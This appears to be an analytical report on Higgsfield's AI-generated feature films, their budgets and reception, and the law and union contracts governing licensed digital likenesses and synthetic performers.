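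The publicity still worked. In *The sheer hell of Hell Grind*, Bleasdale calls holding an event in Cannes during the festival an old publicist's trick, and it got *Hell Grind* far more coverage than *Arena Zero* had. But Creative Bloq compared Higgsfield to a band that hires the back room of a pub in Glastonbury and claims to have played the festival, and said this made it hard to know what else to believe.

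### One episode online

Notebookcheck's *“First 95-minute AI movie” with skateboards, demons and plenty of online criticism* reported on 28 May that only the first episode of the film, about 22 minutes long, was available, on YouTube and Higgsfield's website. The site asked visitors who wanted to see the second episode to register and say what they wanted to use Higgsfield for, which gave the company sales leads, whether or not it intended this. Visitors could then only ask to be notified when the episode came out.

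The full film was shown at private screenings. Higgsfield advertised one at AI on the Lot, a Los Angeles event about AI in film-making, as the "first North American theatrical release", though the hosts had to approve each guest. Journalists saw the film in New York and London in June. Tukueva (2026), in *Film created using artificial intelligence screened in Bishkek*, reports a closed screening in the Kyrgyz capital on 17 June.

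It is unclear whether Higgsfield ever released the rest to the public. The company's website later listed *Hell Grind* as a public project, but the listing offers the prompts and materials behind the film rather than the finished film.

### The Cully Hill Boys and Kök Börü

Higgsfield based its second feature, *The Cully Hill Boys*, on an outside script. Timothy Planagan, an independent film writer, had been trying to sell the screenplay for years. It is about a group of struggling East London rappers who steal a boat for a music video, find it full of cash and end up between two rival cartels. Zholdaskali directed the film with Adilet Abish, an in-house Higgsfield director who had also worked on *Hell Grind*.

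Daily Maverick's *A new kind of movie looks set to burn Hollywood* (2026) reports that a crew of 28, about half of them with film experience, made the film in four weeks. The budget was $2 million. The film used Seedance 2.5, the successor to the ByteDance model used for *Hell Grind*. Its main characters have the faces and voices of real people, including the fighters Israel Adesanya and Quinton "Rampage" Jackson, who licensed them to the production.

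The PR Net reports that the film premiered at The Glasshouse, an events venue in New York. Accounts differ on the date; Daily Maverick says the film came out on 6 August. Unlike *Hell Grind* in its first weeks, it was available online, and as far as Daily Maverick's columnist could tell, it wasn't available anywhere else.

*Kök Börü* is a historical drama set among the nomads of 15th-century Central Asia. A team of 12 made it in two weeks by combining generative AI with hand-drawn digital animation, according to *Higgsfield Debuts ‘Kök Börü’ Showcasing Hybrid Human-AI Animation Pipeline* (2026). Higgsfield premiered it at SIGGRAPH, the main conference on computer graphics. The company hired human actors for the voices, which in *Arena Zero* had all come from software.

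The mixed method took more labour. If everyone on each team worked every day of the stated period, *Kök Börü* needed about 11 person-days for each finished minute, and *Hell Grind* needed about two. These rough figures leave out the writing, but they suggest that *Hell Grind* saved so much labour because software did nearly all the drawing and acting, and that film-makers lose some of that saving when they do part of this work themselves.

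| Film | Length | Team and stated time | Person-days per minute | Stated budget | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hell Grind* | 95 minutes | 15 people, 14 days | 2.2 | under $500,000 | about $5,300 |
| *The Cully Hill Boys* | 110 minutes | 28 people, four weeks | 7.1 | $2 million | about $18,200 |
| *Kök Börü* | 15 minutes | 12 people, two weeks | 11.2 | – | – |

### What a finished minute costs

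Mashrabov had cited $500 a minute for commercial video. *Hell Grind* cost more than ten times that per minute, and *The Cully Hill Boys* cost about 36 times as much.

Most of the difference for *Hell Grind* probably comes from discarded footage. *The AI Movie 'Hell Grind' Made Me Feel Something Real* (2026), a review from a New York screening, reports that the team generated about 100 hours of material, or 63 minutes for every minute in the film. That ratio is almost the same as the 64 generations per finished shot that Higgsfield reported for the first episode, which is reassuring unless the company calculated one figure from the other. If the $400,000 paid for those 100 hours, a minute of raw video cost about $67. At that price, $500 buys seven or eight attempts at each minute, which may be plenty for a simple advertisement made from a template but would not have been enough for the crowded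 scenes in *Hell Grind*.

At the *Hell Grind* rate, *Arena Zero* would have cost about $53,000, compared with the roughly $5,000 that Mashrabov's figure implies. A second episode would still have been cheap by television standards, but too expensive to make for every show on the list without considering the cost.

The budget of *The Cully Hill Boys* is harder to break down because the sources disagree. Semafor's *AI startup produces fully AI-generated feature-length film* (2026) says that half of it went on AI tokens, while Daily Maverick says almost all of it went on computing. Semafor's version is more plausible, since the production also had to pay 28 people and license several faces. Even at half the budget, computing would have cost about $9,100 a minute, more than twice the figure for *Hell Grind*. The newer model may have been more expensive to run, or the directors may have rejected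 more clips. Fans know what Adesanya looks like, so a small error that would pass in an invented character could spoil a shot.

#### What the budgets may leave out

After computing costs, *Hell Grind* had at most $100,000 left. That is about $480 per person per day for 15 people over 14 days, easily enough to pay a team in Almaty. But it would cover little of several years of writing, and it probably does not include the screenings in Cannes and elsewhere. Neither budget appears to include the development of Higgsfield's own software, although an outside film-maker would pay for some of that through a subscription.

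The $400,000 computing figure is ambiguous. No Film School's *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film* took the budget to reflect "what it cost (or would cost)" to make the generations on Higgsfield, and those could be quite different sums. The diary mentions 10 million credits, which would make each credit four cents. If that is roughly what customers pay, Higgsfield's own cost was probably lower. If it is what Higgsfield owed its suppliers, a customer repeating the project would pay more.

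*Dreams of Violets* shows how much such figures depend on what they include. Its two makers said the feature took them two months and cost less than $2,000. Even if it ran only 40 minutes, the Academy Awards' minimum for a feature, that would be under $50 a minute. The total is too small to include a living wage for both film-makers, so it presumably covers only what they paid for software. It is therefore not comparable with the *Hell Grind* budget.

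#### The comparison with Hollywood

Mashrabov estimated that a film like *Hell Grind* would cost about $50 million to make conventionally, a hundred times what Higgsfield said it spent. He did not say how he reached that figure, but it is plausible. An action fantasy with demons, superpowers and scenes in feudal Japan needs sets, costumes, stunts and many visual effects, and $50 million would be modest for a studio version.

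The word "comparable" is questionable. A studio spends that money partly on actors people want to see and on effects that hold up on a large screen, and reviewers found *Hell Grind* weak on both. Higgsfield can fairly claim to have made a film with the subject matter of a $50 million production for about 1% of the price. That may be all that matters to a film-maker who would never have been given $50 million. But a distributor would want to know what audiences will pay to see the cheaper version, and showing the film mostly to invited guests doesn't test that.

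The comparison is much weaker for *The Cully Hill Boys*. Daily Maverick sets its $2 million budget against an average of "many tens of millions of dollars" for the genre, but British crime films are often cheap. *Lock, Stock and Two Smoking Barrels*, Guy Ritchie's 1998 comedy about small-time London criminals, was shot with real actors on real streets for about $1.35 million, or roughly $2.7 million in today's money. The four-week schedule of *The Cully Hill Boys* is more impressive than its budget. AI saves the most money when a story needs things that don't exist, and filming people talking in an East London flat was never very expensive.

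### What reviewers thought

Critics of *Hell Grind* mostly agreed that Higgsfield had solved, or nearly solved, the problem of keeping characters recognisable for an hour and a half. Barlow (2026), in *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in just two weeks*, notes that films at an AI festival in Venice the year before typically ran about five minutes. He thought Higgsfield had largely succeeded if its aim was to prove that AI could make a long film with consistent characters. JoBlo's reviewer found the film tedious and thought it "screamed 'AI' from beginning to end", but conceded that the character designs stayed relatively consistent.

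Mashrabov told Barlow that the team had modelled the lead on a Higgsfield employee, but the rest of the cast looked like blends of famous actors, and Barlow kept getting distracted trying to place them. One looked a little too much like Naomi Watts. Voices were less consistent than faces. Two reviewers separately noticed a character who slipped into a British accent and out again. The slips suggest that the short voice descriptions in the team's prompts specified a voice much less precisely than pictures specify a face.

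Reviewers disagreed about the action. Barlow thought the fights were often the best part of the film, while JoBlo found them lacking in choreography and weight and complained of a jittery frame rate. Few reviewers defended the dialogue. Barlow described a character who says "Cool!" when facing imminent death. JoBlo objected to a Black character who ends nearly every sentence with "yo" or "dawg", and suspected that the writers had used AI either to write the lines or to translate them into English. Higgsfield maintained that people had written the script, though Mashrabov admitted that a few short filler moments were an exception and thought they were noticeably weaker.

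*The AI Movie ‘Hell Grind’ Made Me Feel Something Real* comes closest to calling the film moving. The sadness felt real to the reviewer when Roco looks at a photograph of the kidnapped Lulu and remembers their childhood in an orphanage, but the feeling went when the characters in the flashback began to laugh in eerie unison with their eyes wide open. Elsewhere Roco holds a slice of pizza as if he has never seen one. A system that checks whether a face matches its reference picture will not catch these failures of behaviour.

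Viewers online, who could watch only the first episode, came to much the same conclusions. Notebookcheck described the reactions on Reddit and YouTube as mostly negative, with people admiring the consistency but disliking the artificial look, choppy editing, weak story and lack of emotional depth. The warmest praise came from Chuck Russell, the director of *The Mask*, who told Screen Daily that this was the first time he had found AI characters charming. Russell had no creative role in the film, but his new company had a partnership with Higgsfield.

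*The Cully Hill Boys* drew fewer reviews, and their conclusions were somewhat different. Semafor judged the writing its strongest feature and credited the human screenwriter. The writing may also explain part of what went wrong with *Hell Grind*, whose writers were working from Kazakhstan on an English-language film. Reviewers disagreed about the images. Daily Maverick's columnist, who has experience in digital effects, found them completely believable but watched only about ten minutes, and thought those minutes wooden and a little silly. Semafor found the images over-polished and sometimes obviously AI-generated, and called poor prompting the equivalent of bad acting. The directors had a better script and a newer model but still had trouble getting a convincing response to pain, and in one scene a character hardly reacts to a violent beating.

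### Films as demonstrations

Higgsfield, which does not describe itself as a film studio, opened Higgsfield Academy in August, a free course that teaches people to make films with its tools and certifies those who complete it. Students can read the prompts behind *Hell Grind*, typically about 3,000 words each, see how the team built each scene and then change it themselves. They also practise spotting what the company's instructor calls "AI slop": skin that is too smooth, light that is too perfect, faces that are too symmetrical. Semafor complained of a similar flaw in *The Cully Hill Boys*, its sheen.

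TheWrap's *The Company Behind AI Film ‘Hell Grind’ Wants to Teach You How* gives the commercial reason for Higgsfield's openness. De Silva, whom it calls chief executive although other sources give that title to Mashrabov, said it would send "mixed signals to studios" if they thought Higgsfield meant to compete with them. "We are not in the content creation business," he said. He added that anyone who pasted the prompts into another company's software would probably not get the same consistency from scene to scene, which gives the Academy's students a good reason to subscribe to Higgsfield.

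The explanation fits the company's income. In Sacra's *Higgsfield Orchestrates AI Ad Production*, Mashrabov describes customers with marketing budgets above $100 million who now make 90% of their social media advertisements with AI. De Silva told TheWrap that the platform had also helped film-makers with reshoots and visual effects, but he would not describe its Hollywood customers in detail. Two features at a stated cost of $2.5 million are a small expense for a company with a run rate of hundreds of millions of dollars.

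It fits less well with the streaming page and the vote, since Higgsfield was at least trying out the content business by offering to support winning shows. In May, Mashrabov was still telling Screen Daily that Higgsfield wanted to support an ecosystem of AI-made series as well as films.

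## Licensing real people's faces, April to August 2026

In its April press release, Higgsfield also promised that influencers could license their faces to AI productions, and within four months it had signed contracts with four well-known people. A likeness licence is a contract in which a person permits the use of their face, body or voice for a fee. A producer who has one can make a digital replica, an AI-generated version of a real, identifiable person, with much less risk that the person will sue.

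### The April framework

Higgsfield described its planned "ethical AI Likeness Licensing framework" in a single paragraph. Influencers who signed up would keep "full control over which projects they appear in", and the platform would have "transparent compensation" and "clear attribution" built in. Higgsfield did not say whether attribution meant crediting the person, telling viewers that the performance was AI-generated, or both.

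In the marketplace that GamesBeat mentioned as a possible next step, thousands of people could offer their faces on standard terms, and a film-maker with a small budget could pick one in minutes. Under individual deals, a producer who wants a particular fighter has to negotiate with that fighter. There is no sign that Higgsfield has built the marketplace, and the product menu on its home page did not list one on 2 December.

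Higgsfield left out most of the terms a lawyer would look for in such a contract. It gave no rates and did not say whether people would get a flat fee, a payment per episode or a share of revenue. It also set no time limit, and a person who agrees to appear in a series may not want to be in its fifth season. "Full control over which projects they appear in" covers the decision to join a project but not necessarily what the character does later.

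Higgsfield also did not say whether people could withdraw permission to use their faces. Withdrawal is difficult to arrange fairly, because a producer who has finished eight episodes with one face can't easily replace it, and few producers would start a series if the lead could leave at any time. A contract can deal with this by letting the person refuse new episodes but not recall old ones.

The announcement did not mention training either. Using a photograph as a reference for a clip leaves the video model unchanged, but training on it changes the model, and deleting the photograph does not undo that. Higgsfield also did not say who would look for unauthorised copies of a licensed face or pay for a lawsuit. Its similarity-scoring tool, which checks clips for public figures, could help, but Higgsfield designed it for creators and studios checking their own work.

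### The cast of The Cully Hill Boys

The first known large use of licensed faces was *The Cully Hill Boys*, a crime comedy that Higgsfield released in August. The PR Net names four people whose AI versions appear in it. Israel Adesanya is a former middleweight champion of the UFC, the leading mixed martial arts promotion. Quinton "Rampage" Jackson is also a former UFC champion. N3on is a popular streamer on the video platform Kick. Matt Kiatipis, known as MK, makes videos about streetball, an informal kind of basketball.

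Jackson had a leading role in the 2010 film of *The A-Team*, so he could have played the part in person. But all four had the recognisable face and the following that Higgsfield said in April it was looking for. Daily Maverick's columnist describes their audience as young and male, which is also the audience for this kind of film.

*Variety* covered the deals in an exclusive article in August. WorldPing's *Why Higgsfield Inked Deals for AI Avatars of Streamer N3on* reproduces the article's opening, which says that *Hell Grind* had annoyed some people in the film industry and that Higgsfield had now brought in some humans, "in a sense".

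#### What the contracts reportedly say

Higgsfield says the performers supplied photographs and recordings of themselves, could review the script, and agreed with the company on pay and the scope of use. The company promised to delete their material within 30 days and not to use it for training. It has not published the contracts, so these terms rest on its word.

Daily Maverick gives a slightly different account, saying that the four "signed over IP rights" to their likenesses and voices and apparently never visited the production except to be scanned. Signing over a right normally means giving it up, whereas licensing it means keeping it and permitting a particular use. The columnist was probably writing loosely, since an agreed scope and a deletion date would make little sense if Higgsfield had bought the likenesses outright.

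If Higgsfield's account is accurate, the contracts were considerably better than the April announcement required. Script review gives a performer some say over the character, not just over whether to take part. But a script shows only what a character says and does, and in an AI production the performance depends on which generations the directors choose after the review. Approval of the finished film would protect a performer better, but nothing in Higgsfield's account suggests that the four had it.

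The value of the deletion promise depends on what it covers. Higgsfield could delete every photograph Adesanya supplied and still keep the reference sheets made from them, the discarded clips and the film. If the team generated as much footage as it took to make *Hell Grind*, the clips probably show Adesanya's face from more angles than any set of photographs.

It is unclear whether ByteDance, whose video model the film used, received the performers' pictures or made a promise about training similar to Higgsfield's. If the team used Soul ID, which has to learn each face from photographs, Higgsfield can only have meant that it would not use the material to improve its general models.

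Higgsfield has not disclosed the fees, but the budget sets a rough upper limit. By Semafor's figures, about $1 million was left after computing costs. If the budget included the fees, the four performers must have received less than $250,000 each on average, because the same money had to pay a crew of 28 and a screenwriter. Any share of later revenue would be on top of this.

#### The terms for everyone else

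Most people whose faces end up on Higgsfield have no negotiated contract. They or someone else uploaded a picture under Higgsfield's standard terms. The company changed those terms in July, two weeks before the film came out. MindStudio's *Higgsfield's TOS Backlash*, a blog post from a company that sells its own AI tools, says the version of 23 July gave Higgsfield a perpetual and irrevocable licence to whatever users generated, including work based on uploaded faces. Higgsfield could also pass this licence on to others. A critical thread on X drew more than 331,000 views, and by 26 July Higgsfield had removed the perpetual licence.

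Higgsfield kept the right to train its models on users' material, and it confirms on a data privacy page that it does so (Higgsfield, 2026). Users can stop further training only by deleting the content or their account, but businesses with an enterprise agreement are exempt from the start. The company says it does not store biometric information such as faceprints, the measurements that software extracts from a face.

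| | April framework | Contracts for *The Cully Hill Boys*, according to Higgsfield | Standard terms for ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Person chooses each project | Agreed scope and script review | Uploader confirms having permission |
| Payment | "Transparent", no rates given | Agreed, amount undisclosed | None |
| Training | Not mentioned | Not allowed | Allowed until the user deletes the content |
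| Deletion | Not mentioned | Within 30 days | When the user asks, with up to 30 more days on active servers |

Higgsfield (2026) explains in its page on face data that ordinary users must confirm in a pop-up that they have permission for every visible face before creating a character. This safeguard is weak because it leaves responsibility with the user, and someone who uploads a stranger's photograph can just click "agree". The stranger may never learn about it and has no account from which to delete the picture.

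### The right of publicity

A likeness licence has value only if the law lets people object to unlicensed use. In the United States, they can do so mainly through the right of publicity, which is a person's right to control commercial use of their identity. This right is separate from copyright, so a person may be able to stop a company from using their portrait in an advertisement even though the photographer usually owns the copyright. There is no general federal right of publicity, so protection varies by state.

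California's statute applies to anyone who knowingly uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising without consent. The person can claim $750 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus the profits from the use. California's courts also recognise a somewhat broader right that does not depend on the statute.

The statute already applies to some AI products. The law firm Perkins Coie describes a suit that the reality television contestant Kyland Young brought in April 2023 against the maker of Reface, an app that puts users' faces into clips of celebrities. Young argued that the company was using the celebrities to sell subscriptions. A federal judge allowed the case to proceed.

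Films and series are harder legal cases than advertisements, because the First Amendment protects fiction about real people. In 2018, a California appeals court threw out the actress Olivia de Havilland's lawsuit over a television drama in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her. If every real person could veto a film about them, few biographical dramas would exist. But Zeta-Jones gave her own performance, whereas a digital replica may offer viewers little beyond the original person's face and voice. California's courts ask whether the maker has transformed the likeness into something new, and a realistic copy is less likely to pass that test.

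New York's law for living people is narrower. It requires written consent to use a person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade, and the state's courts have generally not counted fiction as trade. In 2018, the state's highest court ruled that a computer-generated avatar can count as a picture of someone, in a case brought by the actress Lindsay Lohan. She lost because the court did not find the character recognisable as her.

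New York gives dead performers stronger protection in one respect, because its separate statute on their digital replicas covers scripted films and series, not only advertising. *Digital Replicas*, a law review note, highlights that this departs from the usual division between commercial and expressive uses, and argues for extending the right further. It also mentions that James Dean, who died in 1955, was cast in a film in 2019.

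### Rules for contracts and the NO FAKES bill

Both states also restrict what a person can sign away. According to Morrison Foerster's *Digital Avatars Deep Dive Series*, a contract term allowing a digital replica is unenforceable in New York if three conditions are all met: the replica would do work the person would otherwise have done in person, the contract does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person. California's law, AB 2602, is very similar and took effect on 1 January 2025. Both laws still applied in December 2026.

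These laws protect people who sign vague contracts without advice, but they may not help many influencers. They concern contracts for personal or professional services, and someone who only sends in 40 photographs may not be providing a service, as an actor who agrees to play a part clearly is. A producer could also argue that an influencer who has never acted would not otherwise have done the work in person. Having a lawyer can leave a person with less protection, because a vague term that would be void without legal advice may stand if a lawyer approved it.

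Congress is considering the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act. The 2026 bill is the fourth version in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. It would give everyone, famous or not, a federal property right in their voice and visual likeness, which they could license to others. Individuals and companies would be liable for producing or distributing an unauthorised replica, according to Donaldson (2026) in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*.

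Two of the bill's provisions are directly relevant to schemes like Higgsfield's. The bill would limit licences for digital replicas to ten years, and violators could face penalties of up to $750,000, according to Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*. Platforms would be liable if they knew a replica was unauthorised. Piracy Monitor's *US bi-partisan support for AI deepfakes bill to protect intellectual property rights* adds that the bill excludes some replicas on First Amendment grounds and would override future state laws on the subject.

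Opponents include the American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies. NetChoice argues that platforms facing large penalties would remove lawful videos to be safe. A parody of a politician could be taken down because the politician complained, even if a court would have allowed it. Supporters can reply that a person whose face is in a fake video needs it removed within hours, long before a court could decide. How well the bill balances these interests depends mostly on how clearly it defines the exceptions, and senators indicated they might revise it for this reason.

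The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), an announcement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology news site, reported that the House committee had not yet considered its own version at that point. As of December, there was no record of a vote by the full Senate or the House. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

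### A face in the wrong series

Suppose an influencer licenses her face for one science-fiction series. A year later, a follower sends her a clip from a horror series that features a murderer with her face.

If the same producer made both series, she should start with the contract. If the licence names only the first series, using her face in the second is a straightforward breach. But if she also agreed to "related productions", the producer will say she consented. She could argue that the phrase is too vague to enforce under California's contract law, which might work if she had no lawyer and a court accepted that the licence was a contract for services.

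In a New York case that raises a similar question, the fashion model Francheska Pujols is suing the clothing retailer Rainbow USA, which had a licence to use specified photographs and videos of her. Loeb & Loeb's *When Does an AI Alteration Become a New Depiction?* (2026) reports her allegation that Rainbow used AI to show her in poses, clothes and settings she had never been photographed in. If this is true, the court may have to decide whether permission to use a picture includes permission to generate new ones from it.

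Even a famous person can lose a claim over the use of their likeness if it is unclear what they consented to. In 2025, the rapper 50 Cent (Curtis Jackson) asked a court to stop the release of *Skill House*, a horror film with a cast of influencers. The court refused because the record suggested that he had agreed to the use of his name and image (Loeb & Loeb covers the decision in *Jackson v. Kavanaugh* (2025)). The workout influencer would therefore want an agreement that lists what the producer may and may not do.

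If a stranger made the horror series, perhaps from screenshots of the first one, the contract would not help her, because it binds only the people who signed it. She would have to rely on the right of publicity. Her best precedent is a dispute over the video game *Band Hero*. The rock band No Doubt had licensed digital versions of its members to perform its own songs, but players could also make them sing other artists' songs. In 2011 a California appeals court let the band's lawsuit go ahead, finding that the game's maker had not transformed the musicians into anything new.

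The stranger would argue that No Doubt's avatars played music, which the band is famous for, while a murderer in a horror story is a new fictional character. It's not clear who would win. Her claim would be stronger if advertising for the series used her face, since California's statute expressly covers advertising, and weaker if the character merely looked like her, because a generated face can resemble many people.

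The NO FAKES bill would make the claim against a stranger easier. She would not have to show that the series used her face to sell something, and she could also pursue a platform that knew about the replica and kept showing it. The bill would help much less against the original producer if she had signed a broad licence, though the licence would expire after ten years.

Harm to her reputation might matter more to the workout influencer than the lost fee. In a lawsuit filed on 9 June 2026, the influencer Molly Tranchin accuses the lingerie company EBY of replacing a video she had made with an AI-altered one that exposed her breasts. The Fashion Law's *What Happens When a Brand Uses AI to “Alter” Influencer Content?* (2026) explains that the company could post through Tranchin's Instagram account, so followers saw the video as hers. She says it damaged a family-friendly reputation she had spent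 years building, and she is suing for defamation, for breach of contract and under California's law on sexual deepfakes. The workout influencer could not use the deepfake law against an ordinary horror series.

### Who gains from a licence

Licensing allows a performer's face to appear in any number of productions at once, while the performer can work on only one film set at a time. Higgsfield made this one of its main selling points in April. A licence could also bring in money for very little work, and Daily Maverick's columnist expects that to tempt many people whose fame is fading or whose sporting careers have ended.

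Some faces appear to be worth a great deal. Fortune (2026) reported that Khaby Lame, the most popular creator on TikTok, had agreed to a deal worth nearly a billion dollars for his business and AI likeness. But the buyer was acquiring the company that runs his brand and commercial activities, so the figure doesn't show what his likeness alone was worth. It is also a poor guide to what someone with 50,000 followers could charge.

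The benefit to small film-makers is easier to believe. An unknown director with a $10,000 budget could not hire a former UFC champion for a month, but might afford a licence for his face, and the champion's fans might then watch the film. That would help the production get noticed, which is the hardest problem for independent film-makers. It is not yet known whether this works, because Higgsfield has not published viewing figures showing how many fans followed the cast to *The Cully Hill Boys*.

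The same ease of supply is bad for the people licensing their faces. If a face can appear in 20 series at once, each appearance is less special, and producers have less reason to pay much for it. Most small influencers would also compete with thousands of others on standard terms. The four men in *The Cully Hill Boys* had leverage because Higgsfield needed well-known people for a film that would advertise its product. People who license their faces later may not get script review or a deletion date unless the law or a union contract requires it.

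In a law review note, Mundy (2026) warns about licences without an end date. Mundy's example is a joke from the television comedy *30 Rock*, in which a network uses old footage to put Jerry Seinfeld into all its shows while he is on holiday. Mundy thinks generative AI has made this possible and expects some actor to sign away their likeness permanently unless legislators or courts intervene. A 22-year-old with a sudden following and no savings might well accept such an offer and could regret it for decades.

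Some people deliberately accept a loss of control over their likeness. Scientific American's *Jake Paul’s Sora Stunt Previews Risks and Rewards of a Deepfake Marketplace* discusses a future in which anyone can rent out their face, using the example of Jake Paul, a boxer and online celebrity whose AI likeness spread widely through OpenAI's Sora app. Ridiculous clips may do little harm to someone already famous for provoking people, but a children's entertainer or a doctor who gives health advice online would be taking a much bigger risk.

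Even an authorised film can embarrass the person who licensed their face. Unlike an actor, a licensor gets the blame for a performance somebody else produced, such as the feeble reaction to a beating in *The Cully Hill Boys*. This risk is easier to accept for a single film with an agreed script than under an open-ended licence, so most influencers would probably be wise to grant a short licence for one named production, with approval of the finished scenes.

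### Influencers who do not exist

In October Higgsfield made it easier for users to insert characters of their own invention into existing videos, as Angelo (2026) reported on 7 October in *AI video startup Higgsfield launches tool to build custom AI influencers*. These characters are synthetic, so nobody has to license a face.

Many of these characters look strange on purpose. Emarat Al Youm's *«هيغسفيلد» تطلق أداة لإنشاء مؤثرين افتراضيين بملامح سريالية على منصات التواصل* (2026), an Arabic account of the Semafor story, describes sharp geometric haircuts and unfamiliar body proportions. A Higgsfield spokesperson argued that flawless faces tend to look like worn-out templates, and that using obviously artificial ones is more honest with the audience. The second point has some merit, since a viewer is unlikely to mistake such a character for a real person. Strange features also lower the risk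 that the software will produce a stranger's face by accident.

An invented influencer costs a producer less than a licensed one and requires no script review. It starts without fans, the main thing a licensed celebrity would bring, but it can gain them. Emarat Al Youm reports that clips with these characters have drawn millions of views and thousands of followers. As the characters become more popular, minor influencers will be able to charge less for the use of their faces.

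Even if the face is invented, a user who puts the character into somebody else's video may face a copyright claim from the video's owner. Since June 2026, New York has also required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers. The rule covers figures meant to pass for human performers, so a character with impossible proportions might fall outside it. Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *New York Regulates AI Generated and Posthumous Images* advises brands to put someone in charge of complying.

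Emarat Al Youm reports that some creators are already using the invented influencers to promote memecoins. Memecoins are cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes, and their prices can collapse within hours. A real influencer who promotes one risks a reputation built over years, while the person behind an invented character can abandon it and make another.

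## Actors, crews and creators: the dispute over work

Higgsfield made *Arena Zero* without actors, even for the voices, and without a camera crew, set builders, make-up artists or drivers. The people who came up with the story and Aitore Zholdaskali's team of four did the remaining work.

In a statement to GamesBeat, Zholdaskali argued that "technology won't replace talent" and that a film still depends on its director's vision. GamesBeat warned that the AI voices could draw sharp criticism because Hollywood was laying people off and many blamed AI. The two views are compatible because Zholdaskali was talking mainly about directors. He also welcomed being able to try ideas on a scale that "once required entire teams", and the members of those teams have the most reason to worry about their jobs.

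When *Hell Grind* came out, Zholdaskali compared AI to the laptop, which he said had changed music and "gave us Billie Eilish", according to the press release in The Philippine Herald. He expected new directors would no longer have to wait ten years, as he had, to make a first feature. The comparison works better for directors than for performers, because Eilish sings on her own records and nobody performs in *Arena Zero*.

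Probably no actor lost a part because of the pilot, since Higgsfield is very unlikely to have paid to film a gladiator story on an alien planet with a real cast. People lose work when a producer who would otherwise have hired them uses software instead. Some of Higgsfield's later productions needed more people than the pilot did. *Kök Börü* had human voice actors, and *The Cully Hill Boys* had a crew of 28.

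### What the writers secured

Hollywood's unions began bargaining seriously over AI in 2023, when the Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike for 148 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) lists AI among the issues in the agreement that ended the strike. Under that contract, a studio cannot treat text from an AI model as source material, so it can't hand a writer a generated draft and pay only the lower rate for an adaptation or rewrite. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't make them use it and must tell them when it gives them AI-generated material.

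The current contract runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. According to the WGA's summary, it keeps all the 2023 protections and adds one about AI training. A studio that licenses writers' scripts, or the films and shows based on them, to train a commercial AI model must notify the guild in writing. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, but the summary mentions no duty to pay them.

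At Higgsfield, people write the story and software does most of the rest. This approach would break few of these rules, but it would conflict with the performers' rules almost immediately.

### Digital replicas in the actors' contract

The performers' union, SAG-AFTRA, has a four-year contract with the Hollywood studios and streaming services that took effect on 1 July 2026. Members ratified it with 91.4% in favour, Screen Daily reported. The contract has separate rules for digital replicas, which copy a real performer, and for synthetic performers, which do not.

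SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) explains that an employment-based replica is one made in connection with a performer's job on a particular film or show. An independently created replica is one the producer did not make, such as a ready-made copy the performer supplies. The table below follows the Association of Talent Agents' summary of the 2026 terms, *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

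| Use of a replica | Previous contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Producer makes it from ordinary footage, without a scan | Not addressed explicitly | Same protections as a scanned replica |
| Producer alters a performance to match the script | No new consent needed, but "scripted" left open to argument | Only a script the performer had by the last day of the scene counts |
| Producer uses a ready-made replica | Consent needed, fee open to negotiation | Consent, at least a day performer's minimum, and residuals where an actor would earn them |
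| Producer dubs the performance into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from 1 July 2027 |
| Producer uses it during a strike | No explicit ban | Banned if the use needs consent and the performer could refuse to work |

Producers must also have a business reason for scanning someone, though they do not have to volunteer it. A producer who sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same obligations in writing.

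The minimum fee for ready-made replicas matters most for a marketplace for faces like the one Higgsfield proposed in April. If a studio covered by the contract used such a replica, it would owe the performer at least the day rate, a little under $1,300. That is a small sum for a leading role, but Higgsfield's framework had no minimum.

### Synthetic performers

The contract defines a synthetic performer, which it now calls a "Synthetic", quite narrowly. The character must be made with generative AI, fill a role for which the producer has hired no actor, have no human voice, and look convincingly like a real performer without being recognisable as anyone in particular. A producer could therefore apparently avoid the rule by generating a face and hiring a voice actor. The hero of *Arena Zero*, whose voice is also AI-generated, seems to meet the definition if he looks real enough to pass for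 an actor, but an obviously alien opponent probably would not.

The previous contract required producers to notify the union and bargain before using a synthetic performer. In the new one, producers also declare that they don't intend to put one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They have to show that value compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. If a producer breaks these rules, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than an actor would have earned in the part.

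According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, people expected the union to propose that anyone using a synthetic performer pay an actor's full wage for the role into a fund. The idea was nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after the AI character Tilly Norwood. Two studio sources said the studios had rejected it because they weren't yet using synthetic performers and did not want rules for a hypothetical case.

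The union got closer to what it wanted in advertising. SAG-AFTRA says its 2025 commercials contract removes the economic advantages of using synthetic performers. An advertiser that uses a digital replica to generate a performance must get informed consent and pay one and a half times the usual session fee. This contract may matter more to Higgsfield than the film contract, since most of Higgsfield's customers make advertisements, but it covers only advertisers and agencies that have signed it.

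The film rule has an obvious weakness: the two sides never defined "significant additional value". If saving money counts, the rule will achieve very little, because a synthetic performer will nearly always be cheaper. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told TheWrap that producers usually cite stunts that are too dangerous or physically impossible, or characters who are artificial themselves. For a dangerous stunt, he would ask why a replica of a union member couldn't do it. A replica can do much the same things as a synthetic performer, but the member consents to its use and is paid for it.

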